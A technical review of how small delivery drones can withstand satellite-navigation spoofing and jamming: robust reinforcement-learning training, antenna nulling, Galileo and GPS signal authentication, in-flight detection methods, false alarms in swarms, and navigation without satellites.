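Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*, trained small delivery drones to keep apart when their satellite positions are wrong. The set-up resembles the one in which Zongo and Wei tested their two safeguards. The drones cruise at 20 metres per second along routes about 10 kilometres long. They all use the same policy, which once a second raises or lowers a drone's speed by 2.57 metres per second or leaves it unchanged.

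The observation is a table with one row for the drone and one for each of up to five neighbours within 500 metres. Each row lists an aircraft's position, heading, speed, distance to its destination and last action. The neighbours broadcast positions from their own satellite receivers, so interference can corrupt every row at once.

The policy observes false positions during training, but its reward depends on the true ones. A drone loses nothing for a neighbour 500 metres away, 0.08 points per step for one just over 100 metres away, and more than one point for one within 100 metres, which counts as a near-collision.

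### How the training chooses a false observation

At each step, the policy receives the true state S with probability 1 − R and a false observation Ξ with probability R, called the corruption probability. The false observation can differ from the true state by up to 60 metres along each horizontal axis, 2 metres per second in speed and 5 degrees in heading. The position limit comes from errors measured in cities.

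Searching for the most harmful observation within these bounds would be slow, so Zongo and colleagues use the critic's value estimate V to calculate one directly:

Ξ = S − κ × sign(∇V(S))

κ is the list of bounds. The gradient, ∇V(S), shows how the value estimate changes as each number in the observation increases, and the sign function keeps only the direction of that change. The formula moves every number by its full bound in the direction that lowers the value estimate.

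Suppose the value estimate rises by 0.002 for each metre a neighbour's position moves east, falls by 0.001 for each metre it moves north, and rises by 0.05 for each metre per second its speed increases. The false observation places the neighbour 60 metres too far west and 60 metres too far north, and understates its speed by 2 metres per second, so the value estimate falls by about 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.28.

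This calculation treats the value estimate as a straight line around the true state. For a smooth value function, the paper proves that the error from this approximation grows at most with the square of the bounds. The network in the experiment is made of many straight pieces, so the formula is exact only if all the permitted errors fall on one piece. They may well not for a shift of 60 metres, because the penalty changes abruptly at a separation of 100 metres.

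A low value estimate is also an imperfect measure of harm. It usually means the traffic looks more dangerous than it is, so the training consists largely of false alarms. Spoofing can hide danger too, as the simulated interference did in Zongo and Wei's tests. A policy that copes with false alarms may still fail when a nearby drone appears to be far away. The formula also always uses the full bounds, so a false position is normally wrong by about 85 metres diagonally, and the policy gets little training on errors of 10 or 30 metres.

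### Two penalties and what happens without them

The researchers first trained an ordinary policy on accurate observations, then froze it and its critic. They trained the robust policy on a mixture of accurate and false observations, with R varying between 0 and 0.5. The frozen critic generated all the false observations, so the errors were based on the same weaknesses throughout training, even as the robust policy learned.

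They also added two penalties based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p × ln(p / q)

The divergence between two sets of action probabilities is zero when the sets are identical. The invariance penalty compares the robust policy's action probabilities for the true state with those for the false observation. If the policy holds its speed with probability 80% and chooses each of the other two actions with probability 10%, and a false observation changes these to 50%, 25% and 25%, the divergence is 0.19. The anchoring penalty compares the robust policy with the frozen ordinary policy when both receive the true state. It discourages the robust policy from losing skills that the ordinary policy had.

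Zongo and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the penalties. With the invariance penalty alone, near-collisions were frequent even when every position was accurate. The researchers argue that demanding consistent actions without a stable reference destroys what the network has learned. Some failure of this kind is unsurprising, because a policy could reduce the invariance penalty to zero by choosing the same action whatever the traffic. With the anchoring penalty alone, the policy performed well at low corruption rates but deteriorated sharply once R passed about 0.5. The version with both penalties did best.

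### How much did the training help?

The researchers ran 100 simulated episodes at each corruption rate R. With accurate positions, the two policies were about equally safe. The ordinary policy had almost no near-collisions until R reached about 0.25, but the number then rose steeply to about 18 per episode at R = 0.95. The robust policy had almost none until R reached about 0.35, and about 5 per episode at R = 0.95.

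The improvement is modest at low corruption rates and large at high ones, but the remaining five near-collisions per episode at high rates would still be unacceptable. The robust policy was no less safe when positions were accurate, but it may have been slower, since the paper does not compare delivery times. The comparison also favors the robust policy because the ordinary policy was never trained on false positions. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their formula against simpler training with random noise, so some or all of the benefit may have come from training on false positions of any kind.

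### A guarantee that guarantees nothing here

The paper also proves a limit on how much expected reward the policy can lose to false observations:

loss ≤ γR / (1 − γ) × Qmax × √(2B)

γ is the factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. Qmax is the largest size, positive or negative, that the expected future reward can have. B is an upper limit on the average divergence that the invariance penalty measures, so a policy that reacts less to false observations has a smaller B.

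The experiment used γ = 0.99. The paper does not report the B that its policy achieved, but 0.01 would already be demanding. It corresponds, for example, to action probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% changing only to about 74%, 13% and 13%. With R = 0.35, the limit is

0.99 × 0.35 / 0.01 × √0.02 × Qmax ≈ 4.9 Qmax

Expected future reward always lies between −Qmax and Qmax, so no policy can lose more than 2 Qmax. In this experiment every reward is zero or a penalty, which lowers the largest possible loss to Qmax. A limit of 4.9 Qmax is therefore higher than any loss that could occur.

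At this corruption rate, the limit would fall below Qmax only if B were under about 0.0004. Limiting the loss to a tenth of Qmax would require a B of about 0.000004, and a policy with a B that small would hardly react to false observations.

The limit is so loose because the proof assumes that every false observation causes the largest loss B allows and adds these losses over roughly 100 steps, although Qmax already includes all future rewards. For a single decision, the same reasoning gives a more informative limit of 0.14 Qmax. The evidence that the policy is safe therefore comes from the simulations, though the weak guarantee does not show that it is unsafe. Even a tight limit would apply to average reward, not to the number of collisions, and the proof assumes that each observation's chance of being false is independent of the others.

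### Errors that come and go, and errors that grow

Slow-drift spoofing violates that assumption of independence. In Zongo and colleagues' model, each second's observation is false with probability R, regardless of the observations before it. At R = 0.35, a run of false observations lasts about 1.5 seconds on average, and the probability that any given ten consecutive observations are all false is about 1 in 36,000. A policy can get through a single false observation by changing speed as little as possible until an accurate one arrives, but during slow drift no accurate position arrives and the errors continue in the same direction.

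The training also concentrates on large, sudden errors that a state estimator would often stop. A consistency check would at first reject an 85-metre jump, for example, but it would accept a slow drift, which the training leaves out.

The test at R = 0.95 is somewhat closer to continuous interference, because its false observations come in runs averaging 20 seconds. The robust policy kept its advantage in this test, but occasional accurate observations still interrupted the errors. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover a spoofer that keeps to one direction over many steps, and they expect the advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

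Experiments with simulated walking robots support that expectation. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, limited both the size of an observation error and how much it could change in one step:

|pₜ| ≤ ε and |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ| ≤ ε̄

Here pₜ is the error at step t, and ε̄ is usually a fifth of ε. Robots that an earlier method had made robust to independent errors stayed fairly stable when the errors could change freely, but tended to fall to one side when the errors had to change gradually.

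The extra restriction on the attacker made the attack more effective. Liang and colleagues explain that a steady push in one direction is harder to balance against than alternating pushes, and that a learning attacker finds harmful sequences more easily when it has fewer to choose from. An unrestricted attacker could in principle use the same gradual errors, but it failed to find them, so a policy can look robust because the attack in the test was poor.

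The remedy was to train robots and attackers in turn, each against a growing collection of the other's earlier versions. When errors changed gradually, the resulting policies earned 45% more reward on average than the strongest alternative. When there were no errors, they performed about as well as the alternatives. The main drawback is the computing time needed for several rounds of training.

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lets the errors grow over time and trains a separate network to predict the worst safety cost that could follow. The largest reduction in that cost across four simulated tasks was about 190-fold. Both studies' training methods resemble slow drift more closely than training with independent errors does, but neither study involves drones. The total error in Liang and colleagues' experiments also stays within a fixed bound, whereas spoofing can continue until a position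 is tens of metres wrong.

### Training on gradually stronger disturbances

Training on one kind of disturbance might also teach a policy to withstand another. Panda, Perrusquía and Guo tested this in simulation in *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks* (2025, revised 2026). Their task is similar to the one in Panda and Guo's earlier work, in which a single drone flies to a goal past a moving obstacle.

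They first trained a plain policy. They then trained a second policy against an adversary, another network that interferes with its actions:

action = (1 − α) × policy's choice + α × adversary's choice

In the original version of the paper, α was 0.1, so the adversary supplied a tenth of each action. The critic from this stage served as the first "expert" for the next stage. In that stage, the software changed the observations in the direction that most harmed the plain policy, up to a limit ε.

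The researchers judged the effect of a disturbance by the temporal-difference error, which measures whether the critic's successive predictions agree:

TD error = r + γQ(next) − Q(now)

If the critic predicts a future reward of 10, the drone then loses 1 point, and the critic's next prediction is 12, the error is −1 + 0.99 × 12 − 10 = 0.88. Disturbed observations change the pattern of these errors. The training adjusts the current critic until its errors on disturbed observations resemble the expert's.

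The software first squares and rescales the errors. To compare two equally long lists of them, it sorts each list and averages the gaps between corresponding entries. This average is called the Wasserstein-1 distance. For the processed lists 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, the gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.2. The adapted critic then becomes the expert for the next stage, with ε increased by 0.25. Increases of 1 or 2 produced lower rewards, which Panda and colleagues attribute to an overly cautious value function. They used the policy from the ε = 4 stage in the main tests.

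None of this training included spoofing. When the researchers added a constant offset to the drone's position, the adapted policy completed 99 to 100% of its missions. The best of the earlier robust methods completed 20 to 24%, and the plain policy fell in between. A mission counted as complete if the drone reached the goal within 500 steps, even if it had not avoided every obstacle, but the paper also reports fewer conflicts with obstacles for the adapted policy.

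A second test used false positions that changed with the situation and made obstacles seem farther than they were. Most policies still reached the goal, and the adapted one needed the fewest steps. It also had the smallest gap between the apparent and true distance at its closest approach to an obstacle. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that it had a more accurate internal picture of the danger. But nothing in the policy corrects the false position, so a simpler explanation is that its route gave the spoofing less opportunity to affect it.

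The result is confined to simulation, and part of the difference may be due to chance in training, because the researchers leave tests with independently trained copies of the policy to future work. They also appear to have chosen the ε = 4 version partly for its performance in spoofed flights, in which case the spoofing was not fully "unseen". But the ε = 3 and ε = 5 versions had similar average results, so this choice probably explains little of the gap between 99% and 24%.

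The paper's mathematical guarantee is less convincing. It is meant to show that the policy will cope with a new attack that produces TD errors similar to those in training. The proof assumes that similar errors must come from similar situations, but the theorem behind this step shows only that similar situations produce similar errors. A critic can be equally accurate in two very different situations and so produce the same errors in both.

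### Why did robust training do worse than none?

The plain policy had no protection against false observations, yet it did better than policies trained to be robust. The mean rewards in the original version of Panda and colleagues' paper show the size of the difference, with values closer to zero being better.

| Training method | Strong calculated disturbance (ε = 5) | Constant spoofing offset |
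|---|---|---|
| Plain | −51 | −71 |
| Adversary contributes to every action | −73 | −307 |
| Adversary sometimes takes over the action | −73 | −248 |
| Policy must act alike on similar observations | −54 | −363 |
| Practice at several levels of disturbance | −60 | −328 |
| Gradually stronger disturbances | −48 | −60 |

Against the calculated disturbance, the plain policy scored about 3 points lower than the adapted one, a gap well within the variation between flights. Under spoofing, the four earlier robust methods lost roughly 3.5 to 5 times as much reward as the plain policy did.

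Excessive caution probably explains part of this. Panda and colleagues note that two of the robust policies had fewer conflicts but took inefficient routes. The drone loses points at every step until it reaches the goal, so a policy that repeatedly gives way to obstacles can stay safe and still run out of time.

The permitted disturbance may also have been too large for the task. The method that trains a policy to act similarly on similar observations allowed disturbances of up to 4 units, but the route is only about 13 units long and the drone must come within 0.5 units of its goal. If these units are the same, the method treats a goal 3 units ahead and a goal 1 unit behind as similar observations. A policy that responds similarly to both would hardly be able to reach its goal. The gradual method also reached disturbances of 4 units, but it adjusted the critic and did not directly require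 similar actions.

Training a policy to resist one kind of error can also make it less robust to another. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that game-playing policies trained against small, calculated disturbances were less robust to natural changes in their input than ordinarily trained ones. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same finding for policies that play the video game Pong, with natural changes such as blurring, rotating and compressing the image. A steady position offset likewise differs from a disturbance that software recalculates at every step.

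But the robust methods may have worked badly in this task with or without spoofing. The paper's text gives no success rates for flights with accurate positions, so it is unclear how many of the failures the false position caused. The offset was only 0.05 units, a tenth of the distance at which the drone counts as having arrived. Such a small error seems unlikely to make more than three-quarters of missions fail by itself, unless it accumulated during the flight. The training may also have been too short. For the method that requires similar actions, the paper gives 40 training episodes in one place and 100 in another.

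The experiment is therefore weak evidence that robust training is harmful in general. When positions were accurate, Zongo and colleagues' robust policy did as well as their ordinary one, but the version without the anchoring penalty did much worse. Both studies suggest that training against false observations can damage ordinary flying skills if nothing preserves them.

### Random noise and constant offsets

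Adding random errors to the observations during training is much simpler, and many developers already do it, but the usual errors are tiny compared with those from spoofing. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy trained with 1 millimetre of position noise, meant to imitate drift in the state estimator. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) also uses a value of 0.001. Such noise probably does little harm in normal flight, but a position error of 60 metres is 60,000 times as large as 1 millimetre.

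Larger noise would still imitate spoofing poorly if it averaged zero. When a policy averages 32 independent readings, each with a typical random error of 1 metre, the typical error falls to about 18 centimetres. But if spoofing shifts all 32 readings 1 metre north, their average is also shifted 1 metre north.

Developers could instead choose a random offset at the start of each simulated flight and keep it until the end. The policy could then learn to leave a larger margin around obstacles. Suppose a drone needs 5 metres of clearance and its position may be wrong by 10 metres. It must stay 15 metres from any obstacle that it knows only by coordinates, so a gap between two such obstacles must be 30 metres wide instead of 10. The drone will make unnecessary detours when its position is accurate, and the larger margin won't prevent it from arriving up to 10 metres from its destination when its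 position is wrong.

The loss in performance could be smaller for a drone with a depth camera. In a set-up like that of Jung and colleagues, training with position offsets might teach the network to give more weight to the image near obstacles. No one appears to have published a test of this.

### Training without the position

Another approach is to remove inputs at random during training, so that the policy learns to work without them. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) introduced a version called Sensor Dropout. It made policies less dependent on any one group of sensors and kept them working when some sensors failed. The paper left tests on real robots to future work.

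A real drone has since flown with a policy that can keep flying after losing a sensor. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) describes a policy that uses several depth cameras and receives a marker showing which parts of its view are missing. In one flight, the active camera changed and the new one faced away from the target. The drone stopped moving forward, turned about 180 degrees to point the new camera at the target, and continued after some delay.

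Losing a satellite position is harder to compensate for than losing one of several cameras, because the remaining cameras can supply the same kind of information. Randomly removing satellite positions during training may also teach the policy to use them less even when they are accurate, making its routes less efficient.

This training fits jamming better than spoofing. Against spoofing it helps only if a separate detector recognises the false signal and removes the input.

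### Memory of past observations

A policy with memory can use earlier observations as well as the current one. The quadrotor policy trained with 1-millimetre noise receives its last 32 observations together. A recurrent network instead keeps a set of internal numbers that it updates at each step.

Memory can greatly improve performance even when positions are accurate. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) compared policies with and without memory in a simulation where a drone has to avoid other aircraft. The policy without memory levelled off at about 10% success with three other aircraft. The recurrent policy, which has memory, exceeded 75% at every stage of training and progressed to ten aircraft. Simple calculations could recover the drone's position and its distance from the nearest aircraft from the network's internal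 values. A recurrent network does need more computation than a similar one without memory.

The study did not include spoofing, and memory has a weakness against it because the stored positions may also be false. Memory could help a policy recognise a sudden jump, or a position that moves when the drone has not been commanded to move. Slow drift is more ambiguous. If a drone tries to hover and its reported position moves east at 1 metre per second, the cause could be spoofing or a steady wind. Flying west would correct for wind, but under spoofing it would carry the drone away from the place it is supposed to hold. A longer record of the same positions would not identify the cause, but a camera pointed at the ground could.

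## Can false signals be blocked or detected in flight?

Since training cannot supply the true position, drones also need to block false signals or detect those that reach the receiver. An antenna with several elements can cancel much of a jammer's noise, and authentication lets a receiver reject many counterfeit signals. Detection software can catch some of the remaining spoofing, but most of the evidence for it comes from simulations and recordings. A false-alarm rate that looks low for one drone can also disrupt a large group.

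### How an antenna cancels a jammer

A multi-element antenna combines the outputs of several small antennas, called elements, so that signals from a jammer's direction cancel. Suppose two elements are 9.5 centimetres apart, half the wavelength of the main GPS signal. A signal from a satellite directly overhead reaches both at the same moment, so adding their outputs doubles it. Noise from a jammer on the horizon, in line with the two elements, reaches the farther one half a cycle later, so the peaks from one element meet the troughs from the other and the sum is close to zero.

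For jammers in other directions, the electronics adjust the strength and timing of each output before adding them. With N elements, a jammer's noise disappears when

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ = 0 (with n = N)

Each a describes the strength and timing of the jammer's signal at one element, and each w is the adjustment to that element's output. Each jammer in a new direction adds an equation. Multiplying all the adjustments by the same number doesn't affect the cancellation, so N elements leave N − 1 free choices and can cancel up to N − 1 jammers. Four elements can cancel three jammers, and the 16 elements on some recent Shaheds could in theory cancel 15. In practice, reflections from buildings and the ground arrive from extra directions and use up some of these choices.

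The electronics can do this without information about the jammer's location. Genuine satellite signals are weaker than the receiver's own noise, so anything strong must be interference, and the electronics minimise the total power. But this method doesn't remove a counterfeit signal as faint as a genuine one, and it also weakens any satellite signal from nearly the same direction as the jamming. A square of 16 elements at this spacing is almost 30 centimetres across, which is too big for many small drones.

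### What authentication proves

Authentication adds information to the satellite signal that a spoofer cannot produce in advance. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) protects the navigation message, which includes the satellite's orbit data. The satellite sends a short code computed from the message and a secret key, and later broadcasts the key so that the receiver can check the code. If a spoofer waits for the key before forging a message, the message arrives too late, and a receiver with an accurate enough clock can detect the delay.

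A receiver can verify that a message is genuine and still measure the wrong distance. If somebody records real signals and rebroadcasts them, the authentication codes are still valid, but the signals arrive late, so the measured distances (pseudoranges) are wrong. Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service (SAS) therefore encrypts part of the ranging signal, which the receiver times to measure distance. A spoofer cannot generate the encrypted signal in advance but can still replay a recording, so the receiver also has to check for a suspicious delay.

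Authentication does not stop jamming, as IALA, the international organisation for marine aids to navigation, points out. Jamming can also stop authentication from working. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) presents a Finnish study of real jamming in eastern Estonia. The receiver did not completely lose the satellites, but authentication failed for some of them even though there was no spoofing. A drone that treated every failed authentication as spoofing would have raised a false alarm.

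### Authentication on Galileo and GPS

OSNMA has been in service since 24 July 2025, according to *From Testing to Operations* by EUSPA, the EU agency that runs Galileo's services. SAS is still in preparation, and *Beyond OSNMA* (Fernandez-Hernandez, 2026) gives early 2027 as the target for declaring an initial service. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) describes a test on 16 September 2026 in which five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours. Receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from it, the first time anyone had done so outside a controlled environment.

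SAS is designed to authenticate the signal only once every 30 seconds, so it will not protect a drone instantly. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 600 metres between authentications.

GPS does not yet authenticate its civilian signals. The proposed American method is Chimera, which The Cipher Brief describes as a way to authenticate a satellite's orbit data and the measured distance to it together. Chimera is one of the experiments on NTS-3, a US Air Force Research Laboratory satellite launched in August 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Space Force launches satellite to explore new GPS technology*). An internet standards draft, IETF's *GNSS FC Chimera Marker Key Package* (2026), still described Chimera as only a proposal for a future GPS service. The draft covers a faster version that sends keys to receivers over a network every few seconds, so a drone would need a data link to use this version.

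Galileo may help with part of the problem sooner. EUSPA's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* mentions plans to broadcast authentication information for GPS navigation data. That would protect the navigation data but not the distance measurement.

### Detection from signal features

Spoofing can disturb a signal's strength, frequency or timing, and software can learn to recognise the disturbance. In *Reinforcement Learning for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, Noman Chowdhury, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on recordings of genuine and spoofed GPS signals from the University of Texas. The network uses nine measurements of one satellite's signal at one moment to classify the signal as genuine or as one of six kinds of spoofing.

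The network classified 88.1% of 28,391 test samples correctly. It identified 93 to 97% of samples for each of the four more obvious kinds of spoofing, but only 80% of stealthy spoofing samples and 73% of replayed signals. Many of these errors labelled one kind of spoofing as another, which matters little to a drone. The network classified only 7% of the stealthy samples and 4% of the replayed ones as genuine.

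False alarms were a bigger problem. The network labelled about 17% of genuine samples as spoofed, mostly as stealthy spoofing. At one sample per second, that is about one false alarm every six seconds. Software could wait for several suspicious samples in a row before raising an alarm, but this helps less if errors tend to persist from one sample to the next.

Accuracy on a drone would probably be lower, because the researchers used only recordings from stationary antennas and took the training and test samples from the same recordings. The receiver's time was also one of the nine inputs, so the network may have partly learned to recognise the recordings instead of the spoofing.

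### Disagreement with the motion sensors

A detector can also compare the satellite position with one calculated from the motion sensors and raise an alarm if they are too far apart. *Graphic Neural Network based GPS Spoofing Detection for Cellular-Connected UAV swarm* (Dang, Karakoc and Jäntti, 2023) notes that motion-sensor errors accumulate. This comparison therefore has the same weakness against slow drift as the state estimator's consistency check.

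In August 2026, Park and Yoo reported more success with a program that examined the whole sequence of innovations from simulated flights in which ArduPilot's built-in alarms stayed silent. It detected the spoofing in all 20 flights at every drift speed they tested, from 2 to 20 centimetres per second. However, the program analysed the data after the flights, so the result does not show how quickly it would have raised an alarm during one. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten flights without spoofing. With so few flights, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

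### Disagreement between neighbours

Drones that measure the distances between them can also check each other's reported positions. Dang and colleagues used radio signal strength instead of measuring distance directly. Their software builds two graphs of the group, one from the reported positions and the other from the signal loss on each radio link, which increases with distance. A neural network estimates how similar the graphs are, and a recurrent network tracks that similarity over time. In simulations with ten drones, the detector was over 90% accurate. It compared two graphs in less than 10 milliseconds, while the conventional calculation took about 16 seconds.

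The simulated spoofing was fairly easy to detect because it moved the group's destination by about 140 metres. Signal strength is also a crude measure of distance. In open air, a link that is 10% longer is only about 0.8 decibels weaker, and a tilted antenna or bad weather could easily hide that difference.

*Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses measured distances between drones to try to identify which ones are reporting false positions. When a measured distance disagrees with two reported positions, the software lists both drones as suspects. It then adds suspects and their neighbours to the set of trusted drones, and clears the suspects if some arrangement of the whole set fits the reports and measurements.

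Accurate drones can still be wrongly flagged. A drone whose only neighbour reports a false position may stay on the list of suspects because the software tests the two together. Several hostile drones can also make an accurate one look suspect by claiming to be close to it. Bi and colleagues' improved version tests suspects individually, which helps against such framing but sometimes flags a larger number of accurate drones. In simulation, the two versions improved detection by up to 65%, although one of the methods they beat picked suspects at random.

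These methods depend on the positions disagreeing. Park and Yoo reproduced Bi and colleagues' test and shifted every drone's position by the same amount. The test detected the spoofing in only one of 60 runs, fewer than its 5% false-alarm setting would produce by chance.

In November 2026, Park and Yoo proposed a test that can detect some of this spoofing from the raw signals. A satellite is so distant that its signal crosses a group of drones as an almost flat front, whereas the front from a nearby transmitter is curved. A drone at distance q from the middle of the group, measured across the signal's path, receives the signal later than a flat front would arrive, by an extra distance of

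q² / (2d)

where d is the distance to the transmitter. For a drone 45 metres from the middle and a transmitter 5 kilometres away, this is 20 centimetres. For a satellite it is about a twentieth of a millimetre. A spoofer can delay a transmitter's signal, but the delay is the same for every drone and leaves the curve unchanged.

In Park and Yoo's simulation of 16 drones flying straight, the test detected spoofing from 5 kilometres away in 13 to 60% of ten-second periods, depending on where the satellites were. Detection rose to 100% when the formation turned and its receivers measured frequency precisely. Comparing reported distances with known ones detected spoofing in at most 5% of periods. The simulation leaves out reflections and the receivers' internal tracking, and there appears to be no published flight test of a group detector.

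### Changes in the policy's value estimates

Panda and Guo look for spoofing in the critic's value estimates, which normally rise towards zero as their simulated drone approaches its goal. In their test, the spoofing begins after 100 seconds and moves the drone's reported position to a fixed point over 50 steps. The value estimates then stay low. This method requires the critic to keep running during the flight.

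The detector uses a method called Bayesian online change-point detection, which estimates how long ago the values last changed their pattern:

1. Before the mission, the software calculates the average and spread of the value estimates in normal flights.
2. At each step of the mission, the critic produces a new value estimate from the current observation and action.
3. The software considers every possible run length, meaning the number of steps since the last change, and calculates how well the new value fits the average for that run.
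4. It multiplies each run's probability by this fit. It then assigns a fixed share H of the total, the assumed chance of a change at any step, to a new run of length zero.
5. If the most probable run length is at or below a set limit, the software raises an alarm.

Suppose the estimates have averaged −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then settle at −2. Once a new run has an average of −2, each further reading is about e², or 7.4, times as probable under the new run as under the old one. If H is 1%, the odds in favor of a change start at 1 to 99. Three more readings multiply those odds by about 400, to roughly 4 to 1.

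Panda and Guo compared the change-point method with three others over 20 test flights. The others were a recurrent network that learns normal sequences and flags those it cannot reproduce well, the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up departures from the average, and a set of fixed limits on signal properties. The change-point method was nearly perfect. The Page-Hinkley test and the signal limits often missed the spoofing or reacted late, while the recurrent network raised more false alarms. The paper plots the error rates without giving the numbers or an average delay, so it is unclear how far a drone would fly off course before the alarm.

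The test probably makes the method look better than it is. The simulated signals matched genuine ones in strength and timing, so the signal limits had little to detect. The spoofing also ended with the reported position fixed at one point while the drone was still flying, which a comparison with the motion sensors should easily reveal.

Slow drift, which is more realistic, could escape detection because the critic receives the same false observations as the policy. If the reported position keeps approaching the goal at a normal speed, the critic's value estimates can look normal while the drone flies somewhere else. The estimates can also fall without any spoofing, for example when an obstacle crosses the drone's path.

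### False alarms in a group of 50

A false-alarm rate of 1% per minute may be tolerable for one drone. In a group of 50 drones whose false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one drone raises a false alarm in a given minute is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

At least one drone raises a false alarm in about 39% of minutes, and the group averages 30 false alarms an hour. To reduce this to one an hour, each drone's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.03% per minute, which usually means missing more false signals or detecting them later.

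The group could instead respond only when at least three drones raise an alarm in the same minute. If the drones' errors are independent, false alarms would trigger a response in about 1.4% of minutes. But the group would then not respond to spoofing that affects one or two drones.

Voting also fails if the drones all make the same mistake at the same time, as they might when they fly past the same reflecting building. Wrongly assuming that errors are independent can cause large mistakes, as Park and Yoo's signal test shows. They set it to raise a false alarm in about 0.2% of ten-second periods, assuming that measurement errors changed randomly from one reading to the next. When the errors persisted for two seconds or more, the false alarm rate rose to between 88 and 100%. Correcting for the persistence fixed the false alarms, but the test then detected at most 12% of spoofed periods in straight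 flight. It still detected all of them when the formation was turning and had precise receivers.

How much a drone should trust an alarm also depends on how common spoofing is where it flies. Suppose a detector catches 95% of spoofed minutes and raises false alarms in 1% of the rest. If one minute in 1,000 is spoofed, only about 9% of its alarms are real. If half of all minutes are spoofed, as might happen near a front line, about 99% are real. A setting that works well in a war zone could therefore cause frequent, needless disruption elsewhere.

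### What a drone can do after an alarm

An alarm does not tell the drone where it is. Its software has several possible responses, each with its own requirements:

| Response | What the drone needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Discard satellite data and continue | Other sensors, such as cameras | Position error may grow |
| Hold position | A way to measure its movement without satellites | It drifts, or follows the false position |
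| Land | A safe surface below | Water, people or traffic |
| Get its position from the group | Measured distances and some drones with independent positions | Errors in those positions spread |

Landing may be sensible for a single drone, but it works badly for a large group. If each of the 50 drones landed after its first false alarm, about 23 would be on the ground after an hour, and the rest would have to take over their work or leave gaps.

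Park and Yoo tested a way for a group of drones to recover its positions. Some drones, called anchors, found their positions without satellites, for example by recognising known landmarks with a camera. The software used the measured distances between all the drones to reconstruct the group's shape, then moved and turned the shape until it fitted the anchors' positions. This requires at least three anchors that are not in a straight line. In a simulation, spoofing took eight drones 10.1 metres off course. With four of them as anchors, the software located the other four with a typical error of 0.39 metres. In a related test, the typical error was 0.31 metres when a quarter of the anchors gave false positions and 2.27 metres when half did.

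Switching from satellite navigation to motion sensors after a false alarm can cause the same harm as spoofing. If the sensors have the small acceleration error from the earlier example, the drone's position estimate will be wrong by 10 metres after 20 seconds, and its neighbours will react to it as they would to a spoofed position.

Even switching to an accurate position source can break up a formation if only one drone does it. Suppose spoofing places all five drones in the earlier formation 10 metres too far east, and one of them switches to an accurate camera position. Under the same formation rule, that drone would move 8 metres east of its proper place and the other four would move 2 metres west. The group was already heading for the wrong place but had kept its shape, whereas now the accurate drone's east-west spacing from each of the others is wrong by 10 metres.

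Drones could avoid mixing incompatible positions by switching away from satellite data together, or by marking each position they send with its source. They also need to avoid switching back and forth, because each switch can make a drone's neighbours appear to jump by several metres, and a learned policy might swerve in response. A common remedy is to switch only if the alarm persists, and to require a longer period of agreement before using satellite data again. But if spoofing moves the position by 1 metre per second, waiting five seconds to switch adds 5 metres of error.

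## What can a drone navigate by instead of satellites?

A drone that discards its satellite data can still estimate its position in two ways. It can add up its own movement from its last known position, which works almost anywhere but gets steadily less accurate. It can also compare its surroundings with a stored map to get an absolute fix, a position whose error does not depend on how far the drone has flown. This second method requires a good map and distinctive surroundings. Most practical systems do both and use occasional fixes to correct the accumulated error.

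| Method | What it measures | What it provides | How the error behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial dead reckoning | Acceleration and turning rate | Movement since the last known position | Grows faster and faster with time |
| Visual-inertial odometry | Shifts between camera images, plus the motion sensors | Movement since the last known position | Grows roughly with distance flown |
| Compass | Direction of the Earth's magnetic field | Heading only | Steady, but worse near steel |
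| Scene matching | Appearance of the ground | Absolute position | Limited if the match is right, possibly large if it is wrong |
| Terrain-referenced navigation | Height of the ground or of objects on it | Absolute position | The same |
| Magnetic map matching | Small local variations in the magnetic field | Absolute position | Limited, but larger where the field is smooth |
| Ranging between drones | Distance or direction to other drones | Position within the group | Steady within the group, but the whole group can drift |

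### Inertial dead reckoning

Because dead reckoning adds up acceleration twice to get position, a constant error b in the accelerometer's readings also builds up twice:

velocity error = b × t

position error = ½ × b × t²

The table shows the effect of an uncorrected error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity.

| Time | Velocity error | Position error |
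|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.1 m/s | 0.5 m |
| 1 minute | 0.6 m/s | 18 m |
| 5 minutes | 3 m/s | 450 m |
| 10 minutes | 6 m/s | 1.8 km |

If the software's estimate of the drone's orientation is wrong by just 0.06 degrees, the software does not remove all of gravity from the readings. About 0.01 metres per second squared remains in the horizontal reading, with the same result as in the table. A drifting gyroscope is worse because the orientation error keeps growing, which makes the position error grow with the cube of time. At a drift of 10 degrees an hour, the position is wrong by about 17 metres after one minute and 17 kilometres after ten.

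While satellite data are accurate, the state estimator can work out much of the sensors' error and subtract it later, which usually slows drift. This helps less after slow-drift spoofing, because the false positions may have corrupted the error estimates. The drone would also start its dead reckoning from the wrong place.

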